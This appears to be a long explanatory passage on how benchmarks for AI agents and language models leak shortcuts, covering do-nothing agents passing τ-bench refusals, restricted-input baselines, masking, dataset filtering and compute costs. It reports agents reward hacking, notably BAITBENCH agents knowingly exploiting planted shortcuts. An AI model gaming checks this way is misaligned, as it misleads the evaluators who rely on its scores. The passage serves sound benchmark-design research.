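In some tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that never looks anything up. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.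 An agent that printed the whole database passed slightly more, 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks only require the reply to contain some text from the database.

τ-bench also measures reliability by how often an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts at the same task. This figure falls with more attempts for an agent whose results vary, but the do-nothing agent keeps its 38% however many attempts there are.

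The do-nothing agent fails all of the remaining 62% of airline tasks, which require a change to the database or a specific reply. The overall average does not show this, so the result does not mean that the GPT-4o agent was less useful than an agent that does nothing. Separate scores for requests the agent should refuse and requests it should carry out would show the difference.

Zhu and colleagues list the problem under two headings. *Task validity* requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* requires that a pass means the agent completed the task. The problem comes mostly from the checker, which treats an unchanged database as proof that the agent applied the rules. The generator contributes by giving more than a third of the airline tasks the same correct final state, so one fixed behaviour passes them all. Removing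 those tasks would make the benchmark less realistic, because refusing requests is part of the job. It would be better for the checker to also require that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer that the request was denied.

The excess over chance would not reveal this fault, because a control generator with the same checker and the same share of forbidden requests would also pass the do-nothing agent 38% of the time. The subtraction would then give zero. A designer should therefore also report the do-nothing score on its own. Zhu and colleagues include this in their checklist for benchmark developers and note that neither OSWorld (computer tasks) nor KernelBench (code for graphics processors) reports it. They also found that WebArena (website tasks) accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A".

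The repository for UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* includes a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring up to 38% on τ-bench. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists other known faults in grading or specification, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers have marked the original release outdated, and the version they named τ³-bench in March 2026 has corrected tasks.

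A checker can be flawed even if a do-nothing agent scores zero on it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the tool reports success but changes nothing, and the grader counts that report as evidence. The benchmark's paper describes this simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. A do-nothing agent should fail these tasks because it sends no request, but an agent that does send one can pass without any record changing.

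### Acting without the task

To hide the task from a language-model agent in τ-bench, the designer would have to silence the simulated customer, who states the request during the conversation. A model without a request will probably ask for one or stop, and then score the same as an agent that does nothing. The designer should therefore tell the model that a task exists but won't be revealed, and that it should act on its best guess.

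A score above chance is harder to interpret for a pretrained language model than for an agent trained from scratch. The pretrained model already has knowledge it can use, which is how GPT-4 could answer some questions about homes it had never seen. Its pretraining data may also have included the benchmark's tasks and solutions.

Suppose each episode has a customer with four bookings, and the hidden request is to cancel one of them. An agent allowed to cancel only one would succeed 25% of the time by chance. If a task-blind agent scores 60%, the generator may usually put the relevant booking first in the list, or it may have based its requests on real airport closures that the model knows about. The model may also remember the published tasks.

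Two controls help separate these explanations. One replaces every airport, airline and person with a fictional one, consistently throughout the episode. This prevents the agent from using knowledge of real events and most memorised tasks, but keeps the order of the list. The other keeps the names and redraws at random the booking to cancel, as in the control generator for the four-door task. The table shows three patterns the designer might see, with invented scores.

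| Original episodes | Fictional names | Request resampled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 25% | A cue in the generator, such as the order of the list |
| 60% | 25% | 25% | Knowledge of real events or memory of the tasks |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | A faulty mask or a faulty checker |

Resampling alone cannot distinguish a cue from knowledge, because it breaks every link between the episode and the request. It is still the best check on the test itself, because a score above 25% after resampling means the agent found the request somewhere or the checker accepts wrong answers.

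The result in the second row could come from memorised episodes or from knowledge of airport closures. Testing the model on newly generated episodes with real names would distinguish the two, since it cannot have memorised episodes that did not exist when it was trained. If the model is using its knowledge of closures, whether that counts as a leak is the question Poliak and colleagues raised about hypothesis-only models.

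Even with fictional names, an agent can use general common sense, such as guessing that someone with two overlapping trips wants to cancel one. The names might also lower its score just by confusing the model. The designer can check for this by giving the same names to an agent that knows the task.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a rough example of such a control, though its agents know the task. Language models wrote control programs for robots, including for the 40 LIBERO tasks and for 160 LIBERO-PRO tasks, which change the wording, objects, layout or goal of the originals, partly to move them away from tasks a model may have seen in pretraining. Starting each task without saved experience, four of the five models scored 1.8 to 7.9 percentage points lower on LIBERO-PRO than on LIBERO, and the fifth scored 0.5 points higher. Memory of the original tasks therefore seems to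 explain little of the models' success, and even the small drop may come from harder scenes.

### Hidden instructions that were not hidden

The third row of the table can occur in practice. In the same study's self-exploration condition, the agent practises in a scene without the instruction or the grading program. It sets its own tasks and saves useful code and notes in a library. It then reads the real instruction and writes a final program. Its score is meant to measure how well general practice prepares it for a task it has not seen.

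The final program receives the instruction, so this agent is not goal-blind, but the comparison depends on the same assumption that the practice phase contained no trace of the task. An audit found hidden instructions in libraries that should have been built without knowledge of the tasks. They matched 10 of the 40 LIBERO instructions and 27 of the 160 LIBERO-PRO instructions. Good results after practice might therefore partly reflect advance knowledge for up to a quarter of the LIBERO tasks.

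A mask on a robot policy covers a fixed input, such as a camera image or a sentence, but a language-model agent can open files, run programs and read notes from earlier sessions, any of which may contain the task. The designer therefore has to check that the task stayed hidden, as well as checking the score. A simple way is to search everything the agent could read, and everything it wrote, for the withheld text. This would miss a paraphrase, so someone should also read a sample of the notes. If the search finds matches, the designer can drop those tasks and recompute the score on the rest.

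An incomplete mask matters most when the restricted agent does well, because the agent may be using task information that the mask failed to hide rather than a cue in the generator. The usual failures of a restricted agent instead cause it to miss cues that exist. Without an audit of the mask, a designer might spend weeks looking for a cue in the levels when the fault is in the test.

### Rules against leaks inside the generator

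Some generators try to prevent cues as they write the tasks. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, describes one that writes questions about an organisation's records, such as messages and support tickets. The correct answers come from a log of events and a list of who may read what. A language model words the questions, which is a risk in view of the strong cues in hypotheses written by GPT-4, so the generator limits what the model knows and checks what it writes:

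1. The model receives the person, the date, the type of event and a style of phrasing, but never the correct answer.
2. The generator rejects a question that contains the answer, the identifier of a document, wording that hints at the answer, or a hypothetical that merely restates its own premise and outcome.
3. After repeated rejections, the generator uses a fixed, neutral template instead.
4. It limits the number of questions about any one person or type of event, and balances the kinds of answer.
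5. It adjusts the mix of difficulty and shuffles the questions.

The first two rules address cues in the wording, and the fourth addresses cues in the frequencies. Balancing the cases can still leave a high chance level. For example, one group of questions asks whether a person could have known something at a certain date. The generator balances cases where the person could have known, cases where they lacked permission, and cases where the relevant document did not yet exist. If the three kinds are equally common, an agent that always answers "no" is right two thirds of the time.

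The scoring reduces the value of such guesses. In that group, the answer counts for 40% of the score and the agent's record of searches and documents for 60%. In another group, which asks whether something never happened, the search record counts for 70%, because Flynt requires the agent to check the expected places before it concludes that the event didn't happen. The τ-bench checker has no such requirement for refusals. In one of Flynt's cases, two language-model judges gave a plausible answer at least 0.85, but the agent had never opened the document the answer depended on, and GroundEval gave it 0.

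These rules cover the questions and answers but not every pattern in the records. Running an agent on the questions without the records would directly test whether the wording contains exploitable cues. Detecting a cue in the records would require masking a different part of the input.

### Planted shortcuts as a test of the detector

A designer also needs to know how often a restricted-input baseline finds a real leak. Measuring this requires generators with known leaks. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes three such tasks, though they were built to test whether language-model agents exploit a shortcut when they have the option. The agents had to build models that predict a number or a label from 50 numerical features. All the data are synthetic, so knowledge of real people or products can't help.

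Two of the three tasks contain a real pattern and a shortcut. In one, many rows share a source, which an identifier reveals. Each source has its own random offset, so a model can look up a source's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. In the other, the test data contain near-copies of training rows with the same target value. A held-out set contains neither shortcut. In the third task, the labels are coin flips, so an agent can beat 50% on the public test only by fitting that test's labels.

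Two language models judged the final solutions of seven agents and, on average, classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, meaning that the agent had raised its score illegitimately. The rate was 82.5% for the task with identifiers, 72.5% for the one with near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. An instruction to avoid such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Unlike the robot policy that ignored its coloured square, these agents usually used the available cue.

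Prasad and colleagues measured agents, but their data could also be used to test a detector. In the first task, a model that sees only the identifier should predict the public test values well and fail on the held-out set, where all the sources are new, and that difference would count as a hit. In the second task, the result would depend on the type of model. A model that compares rows could find the near-copies even with half the features hidden, but a simple formula fitted to the same features would probably miss them. In the third task, no choice of features would reveal the weakness, because it lies in the access to the public test. A detector that works by masking features could therefore find at most two of the three weaknesses.

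The data also come in sets of 100, 10,000 and 100,000 rows, so a researcher could measure how much data the detector needs. The smallest set has only 20 public test rows, so even a strong leak might be hard to distinguish from luck. However, three kinds of shortcut are too few to estimate a general hit rate, and a detector may do worse on accidental leaks than on planted ones, because designers can plant only leaks they have already thought of.

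Reading the records of agents that score suspiciously well could reveal both that a cue exists and what it is, which a restricted model's score cannot do. In runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of cases, for example by naming the shortcut.

### Labels that a partial reader can guess

Researchers also build datasets from the failures of language-model agents and ask another model, the judge, which step caused each failure. Two audits from October 2026 found that predictors given very little of the input do well on some of these labels.

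*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tests a benchmark that plants one error in the record of an agent's run. A simple classifier that reads the reasoning at one step at a time, and so cannot compare steps, found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of the runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole record, found it in 58.8% of the 311 runs. The way the benchmark plants errors leaves traces, and in the first system the reasoning almost always stops after the faulty step.

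Smaller models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to depend on the cue. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, these models lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while the untrained judges lost at most 9.

On another benchmark, a classifier that sees only the words of the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%, while a rule that always picks the fourth turn got 25.8%. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors (65.7% versus 48.1%) but worse on natural ones (20.0% versus 54.5%). Much of the cue the classifier uses therefore seems to come from planting the errors, although the planted and natural errors also come largely from different types of task.

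Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step as the point of failure is right 67% to 96% of the time, depending on the data. In most failures in their own corpus of τ-bench runs, the agent gave up. They replayed the runs to look for a database change after which the correct actions could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. The other failures are labeled by convention at the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end. On the failures that replay could confirm, the last-step rule fell to near chance.

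Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the score of the best rule that uses only position. To avoid favouring a rule that did well by luck, they choose the rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over many such splits. The average is a lower limit on the chance level, because a predictor that also uses a few words may do better, as Xu and Gao's classifiers did.

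## Cues that the test does not find

A restricted agent can score at chance on a leaky generator because the mask removed input that the cue depends on, or because the agent failed to learn a cue that it could see. Better training can fix only the second problem.

### Labels split between two sentences

Feng and colleagues built two altered versions of SNLI, a corpus of sentence pairs, to show how a restricted model can miss an obvious shortcut. For one version, they made three copies of every pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model receives the same sentence with three conflicting labels and cannot be right more than a third of the time, although a model given both sentences can find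 the answer in the premise.

A premise-only model would find that cue at once. In the other version, Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The combination determines the label, so neither sentence reveals it alone.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
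| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. In the extreme case, the dataset contains only these nine pairs. A model given both sentences can then label every example correctly, while hypothesis-only and premise-only models stay at one-third accuracy.

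Feng and colleagues also looked for cues of this kind in the real corpus, using a classifier built on the language model BERT. It classified 88.28% of examples correctly when given both sentences and 70.10% when given only the hypothesis. When they also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%. This gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. Researchers often call such examples "hard" and treat them as the part of a dataset that requires real inference.

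In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The hypothesis-only model chose entailment, and the model also given that noun correctly chose contradiction. The most similar training examples paired "camera" with children who were smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word alone seems useless to a person. That is debatable, since people tend to smile at cameras, and in another of their examples the word "train" is fair evidence that a boy is playing with toys. Some of the 4.5 points may come from ordinary knowledge. The result still shows that 70.10% understates how well a model can do without reading the premise as a sentence.

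### A door order that depends on the floor

The four-door room can hide a cue in the same way. Suppose the agent always starts facing north and may open one door. The designer wants it to read the colour in the instruction and look for the door of that colour. The generator always paints the doors in the same clockwise order: red, green, blue, yellow. It picks one of four floor patterns at random, and the pattern determines which wall has the red door: north if the floor is plain, east if striped, south if dotted and west if checked. It also draws the colour for the instruction at random.

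When the floor is striped, the blue door is always on the west wall. An agent that has learned this pattern can follow the instruction "go to the blue door" without looking at any door.

| What the agent receives | Best possible score |
|---|---|
| Floor and door colours, no instruction (goal-blind) | 25% |
| Instruction only | 25% |
| Instruction and door colours (the intended solution) | 100% |
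| Instruction and floor | 100% |

The goal-blind agent sees the whole room, but every door is equally likely to be the target. The instruction-only agent knows the colour, but the door of that colour is equally likely to be on any wall. A designer who ran both tests would miss the cue. It shows up only with a mask that hides the paint on the doors but leaves the instruction and the floor visible.

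The control generator also has to change. Redrawing the goal, as in the goal-blind test, has no effect here because the original generator already draws the instruction at random. An agent that cannot see the paint would score 100% on both generators, and the excess would be zero. The control for this mask should instead repaint the doors in a random order, which lowers that agent's best possible score to 25%. In general, the control must redraw whatever the mask hides, independently of everything the agent still sees.

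### Counting the masks

A designer can leave the agent any subset of *n* separate input channels. Excluding the full input, there are 2ⁿ − 1 such masks, which is 7 for three channels and 1,023 for ten. At ten training runs per mask, ten channels would need more than 10,000 runs.

In theory, *n* masks, each hiding one channel, are enough to detect any cue that can be exploited without at least one of the channels. An agent with one channel hidden can do at least as well as an agent with that channel and others hidden, because extra information never lowers the best achievable score. The designer can also skip any channel that the intended solution does not use, since hiding it leaves that solution intact. The room above therefore needs only two masks, one for the instruction and one for the door colours.

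Contrary to the theory, a trained agent with fewer inputs sometimes finds what an agent with more inputs misses. In Room-to-Room, for example, the blind agent beat the sighted one in new houses under teacher forcing. The designer also has to decide what counts as a channel. A camera image is a single input to the network, but hiding all of it would hide the floor as well as the doors, and the test would miss the cue.

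Even the mask on the door colours does not reveal one shortcut in this room. The order of the colours is fixed, so an agent that sees one door can work out where the others are. This shortcut depends on seeing a door's colour, so hiding the colours removes it. Detecting it takes a mask that hides the floor and all the doors except one. With a random colour order, an agent with that mask could succeed in at most 50% of episodes, because the visible door is the target a quarter of the time and otherwise the agent has to guess among the other three. With the fixed order, it could succeed in 100%.

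Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limit in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*. Their method trains text-only models on questions about images, and they note that no such model can detect a cue that involves the missing image.

### Wall colours in simulated houses

A cue like the floor pattern can easily arise in a generator of furnished houses. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, planted one deliberately. Their agents had to find a named object in a house with a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room. Every house contained exactly one of each of nine targets, three for each room. In all 20 training houses, the kitchen walls were red, the bedroom walls green and the living room walls blue.

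In five new layouts with the same colours, the agents succeeded in 68% of episodes. When Hoftijzer and colleagues repainted only the room containing the target, success fell to 30%. The agents did worst when the familiar colour moved to a different room. If the target was a bed and the living room was now green instead of the bedroom, the agent tended to search the living room and end the episode without trying the bedroom.

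Hoftijzer and colleagues did not train a goal-blind agent, but the design suggests that one would have missed the cue. Every house contains all nine targets and the episode picks one at random, so the walls look the same whatever the agent has to find. A goal-blind agent could learn that green walls mean a bedroom, but it would not know whether it needed a bed or a fridge. Since the episode ends when the agent declares that it has found the object, it gets only one guess and would be right about one time in nine (11%). The rate would be slightly higher if two targets stood close enough together for one stop to cover both.

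To expose the cue, a designer could remove the furniture from the agent's view and keep the walls and the name of the target. The agent could not find the object, so the designer would measure how often it stopped in the right room. It could be right nearly always with the training colours but would be right only about a third of the time with shuffled colours, assuming that the rooms' shapes reveal little. However, a designer who thought of this mask would probably already suspect the walls.

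### When the agent never finds the reward

Other false negatives come from training. Suppose a goal-blind agent that moves at random reaches the reward in one of every 10,000 episodes. If it trains for 2,000 episodes, it has an 82% chance of never reaching the reward. After 10,000 episodes, the chance is still 37%.

The designer should log how many rewards the agent received during training. If it received few or none, the run gives no information about the generator. The designer can then start some training episodes close to the possible goals, so that the agent succeeds by luck more often, and move the starting points back as it improves. Alternatively, the designer can take an agent that trained with the full input and already knows how to move around, and continue training it with the mask on. In both cases, the final test should use ordinary starting points, and the agent on the control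 generator should get the same help.

### Planting a known cue

A small network, poor settings or the wrong algorithm, such as MAPPO instead of QMIX on the StarCraft map 2c_vs_64zg, can also make an agent miss a cue. A designer can measure this weakness by planting a cue of known strength:

1. Copy the generator and add a cue that is visible under the mask. In the four-door room, this could be a white handle on one door.
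2. Choose how often the cue marks the target, for example in 70% of levels. The best goal-blind agent with one try then scores 70%.
3. Train the restricted agent on this copy with the same network, settings and amount of experience as in the real test.
4. Repeat with weaker cues until the agent no longer beats chance.

The scores of the trained agent in this table are invented.

| How often the white handle marks the target | Best possible score | Trained agent |
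|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 35% | 35% | 25% |

If this agent scores 25% on the real generator, the designer can rule out a cue that is as easy to see as the handle and correct in at least half of the levels. A cue that is correct in 35% of levels could still be there.

The same copies show how many runs the test needs. If 3 of 10 runs find the planted cue, a single run has about a 30% chance of finding it. The chance that every run misses it is then about 17% with five runs (0.7⁵) and about 3% with ten.

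Planted cues have had mixed effects even on agents with full input. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, they attached a meaningless tag to all the questions of one kind. When the tag looked like a web-index label and was attached to the factual questions, the trained agent searched the web on 40.1% of simple arithmetic problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Tags that suggested programming, attached to the mathematics problems, caused no comparable rise in unnecessary use of code.

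Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent had learned. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. In their experiments, a tag became a shortcut only for a tool the agent had learned to use well. This suggests that an agent will be a poor detector of a task's cues if it has not mastered the task's basic skills, such as walking to a door.

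The kind of cue mattered too. When Yang and colleagues attached the programming tags to the factual questions, which the agent did learn, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. A designer should therefore plant several kinds of cue. At least one should combine two inputs, such as the floor and the instruction, because that is probably harder to learn than a white handle.

The strength of the cue also mattered. With an answer-format tag, needless searches on harder mathematics problems rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the tagged training questions were factual, but did not rise when 70% were. These figures come from one run per condition with 30 training steps, so the threshold may not hold elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' agents could also tell from the question itself which tool they needed. A restricted agent has less information and might learn a weaker cue.

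For models pretrained on text, the equivalent mistake is to run the blind test without any training. Brown and colleagues gave the language model Qwen2-7B only the text of two benchmarks, and without training it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on both. It scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, whose questions about videos of rooms come from templates, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that require the image. The researchers then split each benchmark into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until it had answered every question. Its score rose to 39.1% on VSI-Bench but only to 29.5% on MMStar, a difference that the test without training had not shown. Brown and colleagues still treat a small gain as only a lower limit, because a stronger model might find more.

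### Rare cues and late cues

A cue that appears in few levels barely changes the average score. Suppose 4% of levels contain a staircase, and in those levels the target is always the door beside it. The best goal-blind agent scores 0.96 × 25% + 0.04 × 100% = 28%, only 3 points above chance. If the designer suspects the staircases, the simplest check is to train and test the goal-blind agent on those levels alone, where it can reach 100%.

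If the designer does not suspect a particular cue, the reward estimates of the agent's critic may help find one. In a generator without cues, a good goal-blind critic should estimate a 25% chance of success at the start of every level. Levels with much higher estimates may contain a cue. The designer can run the agent on 10,000 new levels, sort them by the critic's first estimate and look at the top 400. If the agent succeeded in nearly all of them, chance is not a plausible explanation, since the standard error for 400 levels is about 2 percentage points. Brown and colleagues similarly score each question by how well a blind model that did not train on it can answer it.

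A late cue is hard to find because the restricted agent rarely gets that far. For example, a task might have three rooms in a row, each with four doors, where a wrong door ends the episode. The instruction names the right door in each room, and the right door in the third room also has a scratch. A goal-blind agent reaches the third room in one of every 16 episodes. Even if it learns to follow the scratch, it succeeds in 6.3% of episodes, compared with 1.6% by chance.

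The designer can fix this by starting the restricted agent partway through the level. In the third room, the scratch raises the best score from 25% to 100%. The starting states can come from recordings of an agent with full input, but that agent already knew the goal. If a starting state is taken after the agent has turned towards the correct door, its position reveals the answer. The recordings should therefore stop as the agent enters a room, and the control generator should use the same starting states with a newly drawn target.

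### Filtering levels with the baseline

If a goal-blind agent beats chance and the designer deletes every level it solves, the remaining levels can contain a new cue. In the leaky four-door task, the best goal-blind agent always goes to the farthest door, so this filter deletes 700 of every 1,000 levels and leaves 100 for each of the other three doors. The farthest door is now never the target, so a new goal-blind agent can ignore it and guess among the other three. The table shows the result of training a new agent and filtering again after each round.

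| Rounds of filtering | Levels left | Doors that can be the target | Best goal-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 4 | 70% |
| 1 | 300 | 3 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 100% |

The old agent scores zero after the first round of filtering, but the levels still leak information about the target, and further filtering makes them worse. The designer should instead delete only six in seven of the levels that the agent solves, which leaves 400 levels in which each door is the target equally often. This removes the cue that the agent learned but leaves any others, including the link between floor pattern and door order, which a goal-blind agent cannot use.

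Language researchers met the same problem with a more careful filter. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, built a dataset of 113,000 questions that ask which of four endings follows a video caption. One ending is real and a language model wrote the others. To remove cues in the writing style, they generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and then repeated four steps:

1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
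2. Train a set of simple classifiers on the training part to separate real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers recognise easily with ones that they find harder.
4. Start again with a new split, until the classifiers stop getting worse.

The classifiers used features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time got fewer than 60% right.

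BERT soon passed 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still reached 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings without the captions. When the words of each ending were also put in random order, it reached 60.4%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The filter had examined this same text, but its classifiers were too simple to find the cues.

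Repeating the filter with BERT as the classifier did not solve the problem, because BERT's accuracy on the old endings never fell below about 75%. The language model that wrote them seems to have left traces in nearly everything it produced, so there were too few clean endings. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. A filter for levels can likewise only select from what the generator makes, so if every level contains the cue, the generator has to change.

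The new dataset, HellaSwag, used BERT as the filter. BERT then scored 47.3% on it, and people scored 95.6%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a newer model, fine-tuned on the answer options without the question, reaches 87%. The model reaches 93% on GoldenSwag, a later derivative. Models that are only prompted with the options, without fine-tuning, score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), HellaSwag remains one of the most popular default evaluations, although its filter targeted models that are now far out of date.

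Filtering also changes what the remaining questions measure. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. A fine-tuned model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average, which shows that the choice of questions made the difference. But the rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the new set tests a different mixture of skills. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their blind test on the remaining questions, but they recommend doing so before any release.

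Items that a restricted model solves may still be useful for training. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI examples that simple models had answered correctly, mostly without the premise, and rewrote 300 premises so that the correct label changed. A model trained on the ordinary corpus with both sentences as input predicted the new label 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible changes, and 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. It had mostly learned to use the premise, even though the hypothesis alone was often enough to predict the label.

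Rewriting also keeps the material a filter would delete. It gives each hypothesis two different labels, much as a level designer can give one level several goals.

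## What the test costs and what can replace it

A restricted-input baseline needs the same levels and experience as the agent with complete input, and usually the same network, so each mask requires roughly one more training run. The total number of baseline runs is the product of the numbers of tasks, random seeds, masks and hyperparameter settings (learning rates and similar choices made before training).

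### Budgets from published experiments

SMACv2, the StarCraft benchmark with random armies, has 15 types of battle. Ellis and colleagues trained each algorithm on all of them with three seeds, so adding one restricted-input version takes 45 more runs of 10 million steps each. In their experiments with hidden enemies, 27 runs of one algorithm took 36 to 48 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), or about 11 to 14 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, 45 runs would take about 480 to 640 GPU-hours. The true figure is probably higher, because the hidden-enemy battles had at most six units a side and some SMACv2 battles have more than 20.

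Tuning can take more compute than the test. For MAPPO, Ellis and colleagues tried three learning rates and three limits on the size of each policy update, and ran all nine combinations on every type of battle. With three seeds each, that is 405 runs, or roughly 4,300 to 5,800 GPU-hours, and tuning separately for three masks would triple the total. A designer who skips the tuning has to use settings that suit the agent with full input, which makes a restricted agent's failure weaker evidence.

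Evaluation is easier to cut. Ellis and colleagues evaluated every agent on 20 battles after every 2,000 training steps. If a battle lasts 100 steps, evaluation takes as many steps as training. A restricted agent needs only a few evaluations during training and a careful one at the end.

Computing time for Atari varies far more between implementations. The usual 200 million frames equal about 38 days of play at 60 frames per second (Machado and colleagues; *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, 2021), but emulators run much faster than the original console, so training takes less time than that. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) estimates that Rainbow, an extension of DQN, takes five days per game on a Tesla P100 GPU. At that speed, five runs on each of 57 games would take 34,200 GPU-hours, without tuning. Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*,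 reduced a 200-million-frame DQN run from 25 hours to 9 on one consumer GPU, which would bring the same number of runs to about 2,600 GPU-hours.

Large distributed agents need far more compute. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) reports that one Atari run took four days on 100 processor cores and one V100 GPU, or 9,600 CPU-hours and 96 GPU-hours. Testing one mask on 57 games with three seeds would take about 1.6 million CPU-hours and 16,400 GPU-hours. The paper calls its estimate a loose upper bound, and newer hardware would lower it, but few designers could devote even a tenth of that compute to a check.

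A fast simulator shortens training less than its speed suggests. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky et al., 2026) presents a side-scrolling game that runs at up to 33 million steps per second on one GPU. Training an agent on its images runs at only about 52,000 steps per second, because the neural network accounts for most of the computation. At these speeds, a run of 25 million steps would take under a second in the simulator alone and about 8 minutes with training. Yet the paper reports about 1.5 hours per run, and 500 GPU-hours for ten seeds on each of 34 pairs of training and test settings. Regular evaluation may explain part of the difference, but a cautious budget should use 1.5 hours per run.

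Masks can also reduce the compute needed. The settings in KAGE-Bench differ only in appearance, so an agent that sees no image cannot tell them apart. Ten runs at 1.5 hours each would therefore cover the whole benchmark in 15 GPU-hours, and the agent would not need the part of the network that processes images.

Cherepanov and colleagues report a baseline that needs no training. A script that ignores the screen and always moves right and jumps finishes the course in 59% of episodes. The trained agents' average success rate on unfamiliar appearances was between 11% and 60%, depending on the kind of change, so the script roughly matched or beat them on all six kinds. But its return was about −5,000, while the trained agents averaged between −280 and −940 in the same unfamiliar settings. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore interpret the success rate together with the return.

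### A classifier instead of an agent

The cheapest substitute that still learns something trains no agent at all. The generator knows which choice it will reward, so a designer can try to predict that choice from what the restricted agent would see at the start:

1. Sample 10,000 levels without playing them.
2. For each level, save the masked first observation and the rewarded choice, such as the wall that has the named door.
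3. Set half of the levels aside for testing.
4. Train a classifier on the other half to predict the rewarded choice from the masked observation.
5. Compare its accuracy on the test levels with the share of the most common choice.
6. Compare that share with 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of possible choices.

In the leaky four-door room, each wall has the named door in 25% of levels, but a classifier that learns to find the wall farthest from the starting point could reach 70% accuracy. With 5,000 test levels, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so even an accuracy 3 points above 25% would be detectable.

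The last step matters because a classifier cannot beat a majority choice that is always correct. In the original CoinRun, the rewarded direction is to the right in every level, so the classifier and the majority choice would both score 100%. A designer who looked only at the gap between their scores would miss the strongest possible leak.

If the agent may try several doors, the classifier can rank them, and the designer can count how often the right one is in its top *k*. When chance accuracy is harder to calculate, the designer can run the same classifier on levels from the control generator.

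Classifiers also make it practical to try many masks. If a small classifier takes a minute to train, all 1,023 masks of ten input channels take about 17 hours. Trying them all would find the link between floor pattern and door order in the four-door room, which a classifier can detect only if it sees both the instruction and the floor. About 23 of the masks would score more than two standard errors above chance by luck, so the designer should retest the high-scoring masks on new levels.

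The classifier's main weakness is that it sees only the start of the episode, so it misses cues that appear after the agent acts, such as the scratch on a door in the third room or an enemy that reveals itself by giving chase. One partial remedy is to let a policy explore each level and add some of its later observations to the classifier's input. The policy can't know the goal, because its path would then reveal it. The method also needs a single correct choice to predict, which a StarCraft battle doesn't have.

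Published examples in agent environments are rare. The clearest is *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, which used a linear classifier to predict answers from the questions alone. The questions were generated from templates and the answer was the rewarded choice, so this is the same procedure with the question as the first observation. It covers only half of the task, because the classifier cannot show whether an agent could find the object without the question.

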